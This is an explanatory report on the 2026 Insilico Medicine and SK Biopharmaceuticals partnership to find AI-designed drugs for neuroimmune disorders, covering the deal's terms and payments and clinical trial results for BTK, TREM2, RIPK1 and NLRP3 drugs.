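# The Insilico and SK Biopharmaceuticals partnership on AI-designed drugs for neuroimmune disease

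## The two companies and the path from idea to medicine

Insilico Medicine and SK Biopharmaceuticals (SK Biopharm) announced a research partnership on 22 June 2026 at the BIO International Convention, a biotechnology conference in San Diego. Insilico uses generative artificial intelligence (AI) to discover drugs, and SK Biopharm is a Korean company best known for an epilepsy medicine. They intend to find new drugs for neuroimmune disorders of the central nervous system (CNS), the brain and spinal cord. SK Biopharm will pay up to $2.57 billion if everything succeeds, but nearly all of that depends on events that may be many years away or may never happen.

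A neuroimmune disorder is a disease in which immune activity in or around the central nervous system contributes to the damage. In multiple sclerosis, for example, immune cells attack the insulating sheath around nerve fibers, which slows or blocks signals between the brain and the body. Insilico Medicine (2026) used the term broadly when it announced the partnership, to cover neuroinflammatory, neurodegenerative and rare neurological disorders. The companies have not disclosed which diseases they will pursue.

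### Insilico Medicine

Alex Zhavoronkov, who has a doctorate in physics and had worked at the technology company ATI, founded Insilico in 2014 to apply deep learning to drug discovery and the study of aging. He still chairs the board and shares the chief executive role with Feng Ren, who is also the chief scientific officer. Insilico's central asset is Pharma.AI, a set of AI tools for choosing targets and designing drugs.

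News reports differ in how they describe Insilico's location. BioPharm International's *Insilico Medicine and SK Biopharmaceuticals Form AI-Powered Drug Discovery Collaboration* (2026) calls it "US-based", while the Korean newspaper Herald Business (2026) calls it "China-based". *Insilico and SK Bio forge $2.5bn AI neuroimmunity alliance* (2026), from the trade site pharmaphorum, places it in both Massachusetts and Hong Kong. Gordon's *Insilico Medicine, SK Biopharmaceuticals strike $2.5B AI drug discovery deal* (2026) describes it as "Hong Kong–listed".

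All of these descriptions have some basis, partly because the head office has moved at least twice. Gordon puts the founding in Boston, but Baltimore is more likely. Life Sciences Asia lists an Insilico press release issued from Baltimore in June 2018, and the South China Morning Post's *How AI is revolutionising drug industry by cutting pharmaceutical development time* covered the company's move from Baltimore to Hong Kong Science Park, which seems to have happened in 2019. Zhavoronkov said at the time that he moved because China had more data than any other country and a government that backed AI. In 2024 he moved the headquarters again, from New York and Hong Kong to Cambridge, Massachusetts. He told the trade magazine GEN (2024) that the new office held "basically the brains of the operation", the people who choose targets, judge toxicology and negotiate with partners. The small office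 had room for an eventual 25 people.

At the end of 2025, 202 of Insilico Medicine's 317 staff worked in China, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. GEN listed drug discovery teams in Shanghai and Taipei, an automated laboratory in Suzhou, and AI scientists in Abu Dhabi and Montreal. Zhavoronkov told BioWorld that the company makes and tests its early compounds in China. Clients in the United States, however, brought in about 90% of revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Insilico Medicine's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). The parent company is incorporated in the Cayman Islands.

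Insilico's shares began trading in Hong Kong on 30 December 2025. The company had first applied to list in June 2023, let the application lapse and applied again in 2024. According to pharmaphorum's *Insilico ends 2025 with $293m Hong Kong IPO* (2025), the shares went on sale at HK$24.05 and quickly rose above HK$37, which valued the company at around $2.7 billion. The American drug maker Eli Lilly, already a partner, was among the investors who committed to buy shares before trading opened.

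The Bamboo Works' *Insilico revenue soars* (2026) describes three main ways AI drug companies earn money. They sell software, do research for hire, and license out their own drug candidates. Insilico does all three, but little of its revenue comes from software. In 2024, Zhavoronkov wanted software to supply at least 15% of that year's sales. In the first half of 2026, subscriptions and related fees brought in $2.7 million of the company's $106.3 million in revenue, or 2.5%, while drug discovery supplied 97%. Insilico counts as drug discovery the candidates it develops alone and then licenses out, candidates in which it keeps a share, and research in which the partner takes all the rights. The agreement with SK Biopharm appears to be the last kind, since SK Biopharm will own the resulting drugs.

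This kind of income is uneven. Revenue fell from $85.8 million in 2024 to $56.2 million in 2025, a year without a big licensing deal. In the next six months it was nearly double the 2025 total, mainly because new partners paid on signing. None of the revenue comes from selling medicines. Insilico's most advanced drug, rentosertib, for a scarring disease of the lungs, entered its last stage of testing in China only in July 2026.

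### SK Biopharmaceuticals

SK Biopharm belongs to SK Group, one of the family-run conglomerates, or chaebols, that dominate the Korean economy. SK Group also controls the memory-chip maker SK Hynix, which became South Korea's most valuable company on the day of the Insilico announcement. Gordon notes that SK Biopharm's shares had already lost about 30% in 2026, and they fell another 1.7% on the news, while Insilico's rose 5.6%.

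SK Biopharm's main achievement is cenobamate, an epilepsy drug sold under the brand name Xcopri. With it, SK Biopharm became the first Korean company to develop a new drug on its own and sell it in the United States. Unusually for a company of its size, it sells Xcopri there through its own subsidiary, SK Life Science, instead of giving a larger firm the American rights in return for a share of the proceeds. It relies on partners in Europe, Latin America, the Middle East, North Africa and Asia. Its American sales operation could also sell a second CNS drug, but the company does not have one.

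Besides Xcopri, pharmaphorum associates the company with Sunosi, a narcolepsy treatment, and with research on Parkinson's disease, schizophrenia and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. SK Biopharm is also investing in radiopharmaceuticals, which carry a radioactive substance to diseased tissue, and in drugs that make cells destroy a chosen protein. Neuroimmunology is a new field for the company, and its chief executive, Donghoon Lee, presented the deal as an expansion beyond epilepsy.

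### From target to approved drug

Every program starts with a target, the molecule in the body that the drug should act on, usually a protein. Researchers need evidence that the target plays a key part in the disease and that a drug can bind to it. They may gather that evidence in months, or they may rely on decades of academic work. Choosing the wrong target is expensive because the company may not find out until trials in patients, years later, that acting on it doesn't help them.

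Chemists then test many molecules against the target and call the ones that show measurable activity "hits." By a common rule of thumb, this takes about a year. Some proteins have no pocket where a small molecule (a chemically made drug, usually small enough to be taken as a pill) can fit, and the program stops because chemists can't find a usable hit.

It takes perhaps another year and a half to turn a hit into a lead, a compound good enough to justify sustained work, and about two more years to optimize the lead. Chemists change the structure, make the new version, test it and repeat. They want a compound that works at a low dose and has little effect on proteins other than its target. The body also has to absorb it and not clear it too fast, and a CNS drug has to cross the blood-brain barrier, the tightly sealed vessel walls that keep most drugs out of the brain. A change that helps with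 one requirement often makes another harder to meet. Many programs end at this stage because no version meets every requirement.

The version that comes closest becomes the preclinical candidate, the one compound that goes into the safety studies required before human trials. Insilico's main claim about speed is that it reaches a preclinical candidate in 12 to 18 months on average, but it has given two different figures for the traditional time. In June it said 2.5 to 4 years. In its August results it said 4.5 years on average, which matches the total from the rules of thumb above. The saving is between one year and three and a half years, depending on the figures used. The two comparisons may also have different starting points, since the August one begins with the discovery of the target and Insilico did not specify a starting point in June. It is unclear, too, how much of the saving comes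 from software. Zhavoronkov told Gordon that using China as a platform gains "two years of speed at the preclinical level", an advantage open to any company with laboratories there.

After choosing a candidate, a company spends about a year on safety studies, mostly in animals, and on working out how to manufacture the compound reliably. It then asks a regulator for permission to test the drug in people, called IND clearance after the "investigational new drug" application. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has 30 days to object. Candidates that fail at this stage usually prove toxic in animals. From 2021 to June 2026, Insilico named 31 candidates, 13 of which had clearance by the end of that period. Several of the others were only months old, so the share without clearance is not a failure rate.

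Human testing has three phases:

- **Phase 1** tests safety and dose, in healthy volunteers or in patients, and often takes a year or more. A drug fails if people cannot tolerate a dose high enough to be useful, or if too little of it gets to where it should act.
- **Phase 2** looks for the first signs of benefit in a limited number of patients and commonly takes about two years. Many drugs fail here, because this is often the first real test of whether the target matters in human disease.
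- **Phase 3** has to prove the benefit in many patients at many hospitals, usually over two to four years. An effect that looked promising in a small group can vanish in a large one, and rarer side effects can come to light.

A regulator then reviews the whole file, which takes about a year in the United States, and can approve the drug, refuse it or ask for another trial.

Insilico's own drug garutadustat, a treatment for inflammatory bowel disease, gives an idea of how long the later stages take. The company found it within 12 months and named it a preclinical candidate in November 2021. Two Phase 1 trials finished around the end of 2024, and the first patient in Phase 2 received a dose in December 2025. Faster discovery does not shorten these four years of safety work and early trials, and the main tests of benefit are still ahead.

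Zhavoronkov told the South China Morning Post that more than 99% of molecules fail before human trials and about 90% of the rest fail during them. These are round numbers, and he has a commercial interest in the problem they describe, but the 90% figure is close to what the industry generally assumes. In its announcement, Insilico acknowledged "historically low clinical success rates" for neuroimmune disorders. Companies also drop or shelve programs for reasons unrelated to the molecule. Insilico, for example, put its American application for the oral form of rentosertib on inactive status because its research strategy had changed.

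### How drug partnerships pay

Because failure is so common, a company that buys into an early program rarely pays much at the start, and the contract spreads the price over the drug's development and sales. An upfront payment is made on signing, regardless of the research results. A milestone payment is due only if a specified event happens, such as the start of a trial, an approval or a certain level of sales. A royalty is a percentage of the drug's net sales. The headline value that companies give in press releases is the upfront payment plus every possible milestone payment, excluding royalties.

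Suppose a small laboratory licenses a migraine drug to a larger company. It gets $2 million on signing and is due $3 million when the first human trial starts, $15 million on approval and $30 million if yearly sales ever pass $400 million, plus a 5% royalty on sales. The headline value, which excludes royalties, is $50 million. If the drug fails in Phase 2, the laboratory receives only $5 million. If the drug wins approval but sells only $100 million a year, the laboratory collects $20 million in upfront and milestone payments and $5 million a year in royalties, but not the $30 million sales payment that makes up 60% of the headline value.

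Payments in real contracts depend even more on distant events. Insilico puts the combined value of its significant agreements since 2021 at about $11 billion. The deals with Eli Lilly and SK Biopharm make up nearly half of that, and both totals consist mostly of milestone payments that no one yet owes. Chu (2026), in *SK Biopharm taps Insilico in $2.5B AI CNS drug discovery deal*, called the SK Biopharm agreement "milestone-heavy". According to Herald Business, its upfront payment is $4.5 million, less than 0.2% of the headline value.

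## What the agreement says about work, ownership and payments

Neither company has published the contract, so the terms here come from what each told investors and reporters. On the day the deal was announced, Insilico issued an English press release and a Chinese-language announcement to the Hong Kong stock exchange, Insilico Medicine's *英矽智能与SK生物制药达成一项价值高达25亿美元的神经免疫疾病领域的AI 驱动研发合作* (2026). Insilico called the announcement voluntary and warned that its auditors had not reviewed the figures. SK Biopharm's board approved the agreement the same day, and the company made its own disclosure in Korea. Kim (2026), in *SK BIOPHARMACEUTICALS and Insilico to Jointly Research New CNS Drugs Using AI*, reported that disclosure for the Korean news outlet Edaily, and Herald Business (2026) reported the same terms.

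The two companies' figures do not conflict, but each company left out terms that the other disclosed. SK Biopharm gave the number of targets, the owner of the drugs and the exact upfront payment. Insilico gave none of these, but gave the rough size of the royalty and a figure for early payments. In August, Insilico Medicine's *Interim Report 2026* (2026) described the deal again but added no new terms.

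### The work, from three targets to the market

The partners will start with three targets, according to both Korean reports. Insilico's English release does not give a number, and BioSpace, a biotechnology news site, wrote that SK Biopharm had not revealed the number of programs. Three targets could lead to more than three programs. Hwang Seon-gwan, SK Biopharm's chief technology officer and head of drug research, told reporters in San Diego that the company was advancing all three targets at once and that they could extend to several diseases, according to Herald Business.

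It is unclear who chose the targets. On Insilico's August earnings call, Zhavoronkov said that some drug companies name the target themselves, while others pick from new biology that Insilico presents, sometimes when early compounds already exist (Insilico Medicine, 2026). He did not say which arrangement SK Biopharm had. Insilico's press release lists target validation, but not target discovery, among Pharma.AI's tasks. This suggests that the companies chose the three targets before signing and will use the software to check them.

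Which company supplied the targets affects what the partnership can show about Insilico's technology. If SK Biopharm supplied them, a successful drug would mostly be evidence for the chemistry software. If Insilico did, it would also be evidence that the company can tell which proteins matter in a disease.

Insilico will then use Pharma.AI and its own preclinical staff to find, design and improve compounds. It typically makes and tests 60 to 200 molecules per program, so three programs at that rate would mean 180 to 600. Most will presumably be small molecules. Zhavoronkov mentioned "advanced new modalities" in the press release, so the agreement may also cover drugs other than pills, but neither company has explained what he meant.

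According to both Korean reports, the joint research runs "through the preclinical stage". This could mean that it ends when the partners name a preclinical candidate, or that Insilico stays involved through the formal safety studies, which follow regulators' laboratory standards. Zhavoronkov told investors that Insilico usually doses animals of at least two species for 28 days before it names a candidate, but those tests are separate from the formal studies.

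Hwang's briefing favors the narrow reading. He said AI could cut the time needed to find a compound and bring it to the preclinical stage from 4.5 years to two, and 4.5 years is also Insilico's figure for the traditional route to a preclinical candidate. The boundary matters because whoever runs the formal studies normally pays for them, and some candidates fail at that stage. Zhavoronkov said about 30% of candidates traditionally fail there, but that Insilico had not yet lost one.

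After the handover, SK Biopharm works alone. Kim reports that it will directly oversee clinical development, manufacturing and sales. Insilico's press release mentions only "late-stage development and commercialization" as SK Biopharm's role, and Ropes & Gray, the law firm that advised SK Biopharm, used the same phrase. This is probably loose wording, because "late-stage" normally means Phase 3 in the drug industry, which would leave nobody in charge of Phases 1 and 2. The Chinese phrase in the Hong Kong announcement, *houqi kaifa*, can also mean "later development", and SK Biopharm's account covers all the clinical work.

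### Who directs the research

The companies describe control of the early research differently. According to Insilico, it discovers and designs the drugs, while SK Biopharm contributes its clinical experience and takes over later. SK Biopharm says it leads from the beginning. Kim reports that SK Biopharm plans to set the direction of the research and lead the checks at each stage, starting with the search for candidates. Hwang told reporters that SK Biopharm would not "simply commission research or buy assets", and called the arrangement an "Extended R&D Lab", the company's name for using outside technology as if it were part of its own laboratories.

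Each version suits its audience. Insilico sells its ability to take a program from target to candidate, which looks less impressive if the client directs every step. SK Biopharm has spent nearly 30 years developing drugs independently and had to explain why it was now looking outside for new ones. Both versions could be true if SK Biopharm sets the requirements and decides whether a compound moves on, while Insilico's chemists and software do the design. This seems the most likely arrangement, but neither company has confirmed it.

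SK Biopharm is new to neuroimmune disease, which limits how much of the work it can direct, at least at first. Insilico Medicine nonetheless credited it with "extensive development and clinical capabilities in neuroimmune disorders". SK Biopharm's record in epilepsy should help it judge whether a compound reaches the brain and is safe enough to develop, but it has less experience to help it judge whether an immune target is the right one.

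If a payment depends on a compound passing a check, the company leading the check has some influence over whether it has to pay. Drug contracts commonly address this with written criteria, a joint committee and a procedure for settling disputes. Neither company has mentioned any of these.

### Who owns the results

SK Biopharm will own the drug candidates that come out of the joint research and will hold exclusive worldwide rights to develop and sell them. Insilico therefore cannot license them to anyone else, and its remaining interest is financial. SK Biopharm can presumably choose which disease to try first and whether to sell a drug itself or bring in a partner for a particular region. It could also shelve a drug, unless the contract obliges it to keep working on it.

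Insilico sometimes keeps a larger share of the rights. It and Hygtia Therapeutics, a Chinese company, each hold half of the worldwide rights to ISM8969, a drug meant to reduce inflammation in the brain. Insilico already had that molecule to bargain with, whereas SK Biopharm is paying for drugs that the partners still have to find.

The disclosed terms cover only the drug candidates. Chemists make many compounds for each candidate they choose, and the companies have not said who keeps the rest or whether Insilico may use them elsewhere. It is also unclear who may keep and use the data. SK Biopharm wants to keep the design and test results to build its own AI capability, while Insilico tells shareholders that data from its collaborations help improve Pharma.AI.

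A contract can let both companies use the same data. But if it lets Insilico train its Pharma.AI software on results from this project, SK Biopharm's competitors could benefit when they hire Insilico. If it doesn't, the partnership will improve Pharma.AI less than Insilico's own programs do.

### The payments

SK Biopharm pays a non-refundable $4.5 million upfront. Milestone payments could add as much as $2.568 billion, for a maximum total of $2.5725 billion, or about 3.95 trillion won at the exchange rate SK Biopharm used. Insilico describes the total as more than $2.5 billion. Press figures ranging from $2.5 billion to $2.572 billion are roundings of the same sum.

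Insilico's public statements about the deal do not give the $4.5 million upfront figure. The company told investors that it could receive up to $18 million in upfront and near-term milestone payments, which leaves at most $13.5 million for the near-term milestones. Neither company has published the $13.5 million figure, but the inference is fairly safe. Ropes & Gray, which worked for SK Biopharm, also described the $18 million as covering both kinds of payment, so the two companies appear to include the same payments in that total.

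| Payment | Amount | When SK Biopharm owes it |
|---|---|---|
| Upfront payment | $4.5 million | On signing, non-refundable |
| Near-term milestones | Up to $13.5 million (by subtraction) | After early events that the companies have not named |
| All other milestones | Up to $2,554.5 million (by subtraction) | After later development, regulatory and sales events |
| Headline value | Up to $2,572.5 million | Only if every milestone event happens |
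| Royalty | A single-digit percentage of net sales, on top of the headline value | If a drug reaches the market |

BioSpace and pharmaphorum wrongly reported the whole $18 million as an upfront payment, overstating the guaranteed money fourfold. Gordon came closer, writing that Insilico was expected to get $18 million in the near term, but that amount is the maximum. It is also 0.7% of the headline value. Fierce Biotech kept to Insilico's wording and called the structure "heavily backloaded".

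According to Kim, SK Biopharm said it had reduced its research risk by paying little upfront and tying the rest to results in both discovery and development. Some of the near-term money is therefore probably due before any human trial, perhaps when the partners name a preclinical candidate. The first candidates would come between June and December 2027 on Insilico's usual timeline of 12 to 18 months, or in mid-2028 on Hwang's timeline of two years. Insilico has not said what it means by "near-term", so either date could fit.

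The companies have not said how they divide the money among the three targets. An even split would give each target $1.5 million upfront, up to $4.5 million in near-term milestones and up to $857.5 million in all. Dropping one target would then cut the most Insilico could earn by about a third.

The royalty could matter more than any single milestone if a drug sells well. A single-digit rate on a drug with $500 million in yearly net sales could bring Insilico between $5 million and nearly $50 million a year. Insilico's press release includes royalties in its total of more than $2.5 billion, but the upfront payment and milestones alone add up to the full $2.5725 billion.

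### What the companies have not disclosed

The companies have not disclosed some of the terms that outsiders would need to judge the deal. The most important scientifically are the drug targets. Without knowing them, outsiders cannot check whether evidence from patients supports the choice of targets, whether earlier drugs against the same proteins failed, or how many competitors are working on them. The companies have a good reason for secrecy, since a competitor that knew the targets could start work on them too.

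The time and cost of the trials are hard to estimate without knowing the diseases. Researchers may see an effect fairly soon in a disease with frequent relapses, because they can count the relapses, but they may have to follow patients for years if the disease worsens slowly. The disease also determines how many people might take the drug, and therefore whether sales could be high enough to trigger the largest payments.

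The companies have said that the milestone payments are tied to development, regulatory and sales milestones, but they have not disclosed the size of each payment or the event that triggers it. If most of the $2.568 billion depends on sales, SK Biopharm could win approval for a drug and still owe only a small part of that sum.

SK Biopharm's commitment depends on its termination rights. Drug contracts often let the paying company leave after giving notice. If this one does, SK Biopharm could stop after a disappointing first year, having paid little more than the $4.5 million. Insilico might then get the molecules back and offer them to another company, or SK Biopharm might keep them without developing them.

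SK Biopharm's exclusive rights cover the drugs that come out of the project. Those rights would not by themselves stop Insilico from designing different molecules against the same three targets, for itself or another client, unless the contract also ruled that out. SK Biopharm would naturally want such a restriction. Insilico has reason to resist one, because besides ISM8969 it has collaborations on CNS diseases with two other companies, China Medical System and Tenacia Biotechnology. SK Biopharm's chief executive, Donghoon Lee, has said that the company can repeat the model whenever it identifies a new target, but neither company has disclosed any right to add targets or the price of doing so.

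The companies also have not said who pays for the laboratory work, which may be the most pressing term for Insilico over the next two years. Insilico's cost of revenue, mainly staff and outside laboratories, was $10.3 million in the first half of 2026. If Insilico bears such costs here, an average of $1.5 million per target must cover the chemists, up to 200 compounds and the first animal studies, and the company could spend more than it receives until a milestone payment arrives. If SK Biopharm covers them separately, Insilico risks much less, and SK Biopharm's early spending will exceed the $4.5 million.

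## How immune activity damages the brain, and which drugs have tried to stop it

Other companies have tested drugs against several immune targets in the brain, and those trials give a fair idea of how hard the field is. SK Biopharm and Insilico have not disclosed their targets, so the drugs described here are examples from the field and don't indicate what the partners are working on.

### How protection turns into damage

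Microglia are the brain's resident immune cells. They clear dead cells and debris, and when they detect an infection or injury they release cytokines, signaling proteins that activate other cells. Astrocytes, star-shaped support cells, supply neurons with nutrients and help keep the blood-brain barrier tight.

T cells and B cells circulate in the blood, and few enter a healthy brain. T cells recognize particular protein fragments, then kill the cells that carry them or direct other immune cells to attack. B cells make antibodies and also help activate T cells. In multiple sclerosis, both cross into the brain and spinal cord and attack the sheath around nerve fibers. The patient may then have a relapse, a bout of new symptoms such as blurred vision or a weak leg.

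An immune response does the most harm when its cause doesn't go away. Microglia can clear a few bacteria in days and then return to their resting state. But they can't easily digest the protein clumps that build up in Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease, so they may keep releasing cytokines for years. Those cytokines change astrocytes, which then support neurons less well. Dying neurons leave more debris, which activates more microglia.

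Even then, microglia may also be protecting the brain. In mice that accumulate amyloid, the protein that forms plaques in Alzheimer's disease, microglia gather around each plaque and compact it. Mice without TREM2, a receptor on microglia, have fewer of these cells at the plaques and more damage to nearby nerve fibers, according to the review *Microglia-mediated neuroinflammation in Alzheimer’s disease*. A drug that simply shut microglia down could therefore worsen the damage.

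In the later stages of multiple sclerosis, many patients worsen steadily without relapses, partly because microglia stay active at the edges of old lesions, which slowly expand. Drugs that act mainly on T and B cells in the blood do little about this, which is the main argument for immune drugs that can cross the blood-brain barrier.

### The NLRP3 pathway, step by step

NLRP3 is a protein inside microglia and some other immune cells. When it detects trouble, it starts to assemble an inflammasome, a cluster of proteins that sets off inflammation. The usual account runs as follows:

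1. A receptor on the cell's surface binds a piece of a bacterium or a molecule from damaged tissue. The cell responds by making more NLRP3 and an inactive form of the cytokine interleukin-1 beta.
2. A further signal triggers NLRP3. Injured cells may leak ATP, the molecule that cells use for energy. Or the microglial cell may swallow clumps of amyloid or of alpha-synuclein, the protein that accumulates in Parkinson's disease, and the clumps may rupture the compartment that should digest them. Many triggers make potassium flow out of the cell, and the loss of potassium activates NLRP3.
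3. The NLRP3 molecules join together and attract an adapter protein called ASC, which forms filaments. The filaments collect many copies of an inactive enzyme, procaspase-1.
4. Packed closely together, these copies cut one another and become the active enzyme, caspase-1.
5. Caspase-1 cuts interleukin-1 beta into its active form. It also cuts a protein called gasdermin D, whose fragments make holes in the cell's outer membrane. Interleukin-1 beta escapes through the holes, and the cell often swells and bursts.
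6. Interleukin-1 beta binds to receptors on neighboring cells. Microglia and astrocytes release more cytokines, and blood vessels let more immune cells through. Neurons lose connections and some die, while the contents of burst cells can trigger NLRP3 in other microglia.

A drug that stops NLRP3 from assembling should prevent everything from the third step on. Microglia should make less of the active form of interleukin-1 beta and fewer of them should burst, although they can still cause inflammation in other ways. Researchers can test part of this in a blood sample by stimulating the white cells and measuring how much interleukin-1 beta they release. It is much harder to determine whether neurons then survive longer. If inflammation in Parkinson's disease is mostly a result of neurons dying, blocking it may change little.

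The main risk is infection, since the body uses the same pathway to fight microbes. Canakinumab, an antibody that blocks interleukin-1 beta directly, reduced cardiovascular events in a trial of about 10,000 heart patients but slightly raised the rate of fatal infections. An NLRP3 inhibitor may be safer because the body can still make interleukin-1 beta in other ways. But people with Parkinson's disease are mostly old and would take it for many years.

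### BTK inhibitors in multiple sclerosis

Bruton's tyrosine kinase (BTK) is an enzyme that relays signals inside B cells and microglia. A pill that blocks it and reaches the brain might therefore prevent relapses and slow the damage between them. Two such drugs, Sanofi's tolebrutinib and Roche's fenebrutinib, have been tested in Phase 3 trials.

Tolebrutinib's best result came from HERCULES, a trial of 1,131 people, according to BioCentury's *EMA’s CHMP backs Sanofi BTK inhibitor rebuffed by FDA* (2026). The participants had not relapsed recently and had secondary progressive multiple sclerosis, the stage at which patients who once had relapses worsen steadily. Tolebrutinib lowered their risk of a lasting increase in disability by 31% compared with placebo, according to Particle.news' *EU Drug Panel Backs Sanofi’s Cenrifki for Non‑Relapsing SPMS*. But it missed the main goal of two trials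 in relapsing disease, GEMINI 1 and 2, and failed in primary progressive multiple sclerosis, which worsens from the start.

American and European regulators reached opposite decisions on this evidence. The FDA (2025) refused approval on 23 December 2025. The European Commission approved the drug, as Cenrifki, for secondary progressive multiple sclerosis without relapses in the past two years. Pinching (2026) reported the European approval in *Cenrifki approved in EU for secondary progressive multiple sclerosis* on 23 June, the day after SK Biopharm and Insilico announced their agreement.

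The FDA doubted that the average benefit in HERCULES applied to most of the patients. It compared groups by hazard ratio, the rate of worsening on tolebrutinib divided by the rate on placebo. A ratio of 0.78 means the rate was 22% lower on tolebrutinib.

| Patients in HERCULES | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| With actively inflamed lesions on the first scan (13% of patients) | 0.35 (0.18 to 0.66) |
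| Without such lesions | 0.78 (0.60 to 1.01) |
| No earlier multiple sclerosis drug (about 25%) | 0.39 (0.24 to 0.64) |
| One earlier drug | 0.65 (0.41 to 1.03) |
| Two or more earlier drugs | 0.90 (0.64 to 1.27) |

The benefit looks largest in patients with active inflammation, who can already take other approved drugs. Patients without active inflammation have no approved drugs, and their result just misses statistical significance, being consistent with either a 40% reduction or no reduction. The FDA acknowledged that such comparisons are not conclusive, but it wanted more certainty because of the danger to the liver.

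Six of about 2,700 patients in the Phase 3 program met Hy's Law, a combination of blood results that indicates serious drug-induced liver injury. As a rule of thumb, one in ten such patients dies or needs a transplant. One of the six died after a transplant. The FDA noted that most drugs withdrawn over liver damage had caused death or transplantation in no more than 1 patient in 10,000. After Sanofi switched to weekly blood tests, there were no more deaths or transplants, but the FDA still expected some if the drug was used more widely.

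In *Tolebrutinib liver safety*, Giovannoni (2026) asked the FDA in October to reconsider. He is a neurologist on the steering committees for both HERCULES and the fenebrutinib trials, so he is well informed but has a stake in the outcome. He argued that the danger is brief, because all six cases began in the first 90 days. He proposed that for 12 weeks pharmacies hand out one week's tablets at a time, and only after a satisfactory blood test.

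One patient's liver enzyme level rose from 1.6 to 13 times the upper limit of normal between weeks 4 and 5. Monthly tests would have missed the rise, but the injury can develop so fast that Giovannoni accepts even weekly tests would not catch every case in time. There were 5 Hy's Law cases among 2,006 patients before weekly testing and 1 among 920 with it, a difference he accepts could be due to chance. His argument is reasonable for patients with no alternative, but it does not resolve the FDA's doubts about how many of them benefit.

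The European Medicines Agency also considers liver injury the most worrying side effect, and the instructions it approved require liver tests before and during treatment. The two agencies therefore agree that the risk exists but disagree about whether the benefit justifies it. In the United States, Sanofi had until 23 December 2026 to resubmit, take another permitted step or ask for more time.

Fenebrutinib reduced relapses by 51% and 58% compared with teriflunomide, an older pill, in two Phase 3 trials, FENhance 1 and 2, according to Roche (2026). Tolebrutinib had failed to beat teriflunomide in GEMINI. Comparing separate trials is risky, but the two drugs seem to have produced quite different results in the same disease despite sharing a target. A drug's failure is therefore weak evidence against its target, and the design of the molecule matters a good deal.

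Fenebrutinib's effect on disability is less clear. Roche reports a "consistent, positive trend" in the relapsing trials, wording that usually means the difference was not statistically significant. Brain scans give some support for a benefit. Gawel (2026) reports in *Fenebrutinib bests ocrelizumab, teriflunomide in slowing multiple sclerosis lesion growth* that chronic active lesions grew less on fenebrutinib than on teriflunomide or on ocrelizumab, an antibody that removes B cells. This would be expected if the drug calmed microglia in the brain, but a scan cannot show directly which cells it acted on.

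In September 2026 the FDA accepted Roche's application for fenebrutinib in both relapsing and primary progressive multiple sclerosis. It also granted priority review (dpa-AFX, *FDA Grants Priority Review To Fenebrutinib NDA*, 2026), so a decision is likely in the first half of 2027. Alvarado (2026) wrote in *FDA starts review of Roche’s multiple sclerosis pill* that the program still faced safety questions, and Giovannoni says fenebrutinib can harm the liver too.

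### A TREM2 antibody in Alzheimer's disease

The American company Alector tried to make microglia more active. Its antibody AL002 stimulates TREM2, the receptor that helps these cells gather around plaques. The human evidence for targeting TREM2 was unusually good. People with certain variants that weaken the receptor are two to four times as likely to develop late-onset Alzheimer's disease, according to *Next-generation TREM2-targeted therapies for Alzheimer's disease* (Shi, 2026).

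Alector's Phase 2 trial, INVOKE-2, tested AL002 in 381 people with early Alzheimer's disease. They received one of three doses or a placebo by infusion every four weeks, for 48 to 96 weeks. Doctors rated their memory and daily functioning on an 18-point scale on which higher scores are worse. By week 96, patients on the lowest dose had worsened by 0.31 points less than those on placebo, according to ReachMD's *AL002 in Early Alzheimer’s Disease Misses Phase 2 Endpoint* (2026). Patients on the middle dose had worsened by 0.13 points more than those on placebo, and patients on the highest dose by 0.17 points less. None of these differences was statistically significant.

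Results at earlier visits were also mixed. The EU Clinical Trials Register's *Clinical Trial Results* (2025) lists a small advantage for all three doses at week 24, but by week 72 patients on the low and middle doses were doing worse than those on placebo. None of these differences was significant either. The register lists only 356 participants, and it is unclear why.

The clinical scores alone could not rule out a modest benefit. For the lowest dose, the confidence interval ran from 1.61 points better than placebo to 0.98 points worse. That range includes the 0.45 points by which lecanemab, an approved antibody against amyloid, slowed decline on the same scale. But AL002 also did not reduce amyloid on brain scans, according to the review *Microglia in Alzheimer’s disease*, and clearing amyloid was a major reason for giving it. Alector ended the long-term extension of the trial.

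The antibody also had a serious side effect. Some patients' scans showed the swelling and small bleeds that antibodies against amyloid can cause. These were more frequent and more severe in people with two copies of APOE ε4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Alector stopped treating all 15 participants with two copies and enrolled no more of them.

### RIPK1 inhibitors in ALS

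Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) destroys the neurons that control muscles. Microglia and astrocytes make a lot of RIPK1, an enzyme that promotes inflammation and some forms of cell death. Denali Therapeutics, which later worked with Sanofi, went through three molecules before it could properly test blocking RIPK1.

Denali stopped the first, DNL104, in 2017 because of liver toxicity, according to *Immune Signaling Kinases in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis (ALS) and Frontotemporal Dementia (FTD)*. The second, DNL747, caused anemia and bleeding in monkeys. *RIPK1 signaling pathways* reports that the developers cut the planned human dose from 200 mg to 50 mg twice a day, and later dropped the drug because an effective dose might be toxic.

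The third molecule, SAR443820, reached a Phase 2 trial, HIMALAYA, with 305 patients at 63 sites in 13 countries. Two-thirds received the drug and the rest received a placebo for 24 weeks. Patients on the drug lost 6.73 points on a 48-point scale of physical function, while those on placebo lost 6.32 (Ciccone, 2026, *RIPK1 Inhibitor Fails to Slow Functional Decline in Phase 2 ALS Trial*). The largest benefit within the confidence interval is 0.88 points, about a seventh of the decline on placebo.

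More patients stopped taking the drug than the placebo (14% against 5%), most often because of raised liver enzymes. Seven of the 202 patients on the drug died, as did two of the 102 on placebo. Investigators attributed none of the deaths to the drug, and too few patients died to show a difference between the groups. Merit Cudkowicz, who led the study, and colleagues concluded that the findings did not support developing SAR443820 further for ALS. They could not rule out that another RIPK1 inhibitor, or treatment at another stage of the disease, might help.

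### NLRP3 inhibitors in Parkinson's disease

NLRP3 inhibitors, including Insilico's ISM8969, are at a much earlier stage, and no published trial has shown that one slows Parkinson's disease. Two competitors, NodThera's NT-0796 and Ventyx's VTX3232, have been tested in patients for about four weeks, in trials that measured safety and markers of inflammation. Parkinson's disease progresses over years, so a trial that short cannot show whether a drug slows it.

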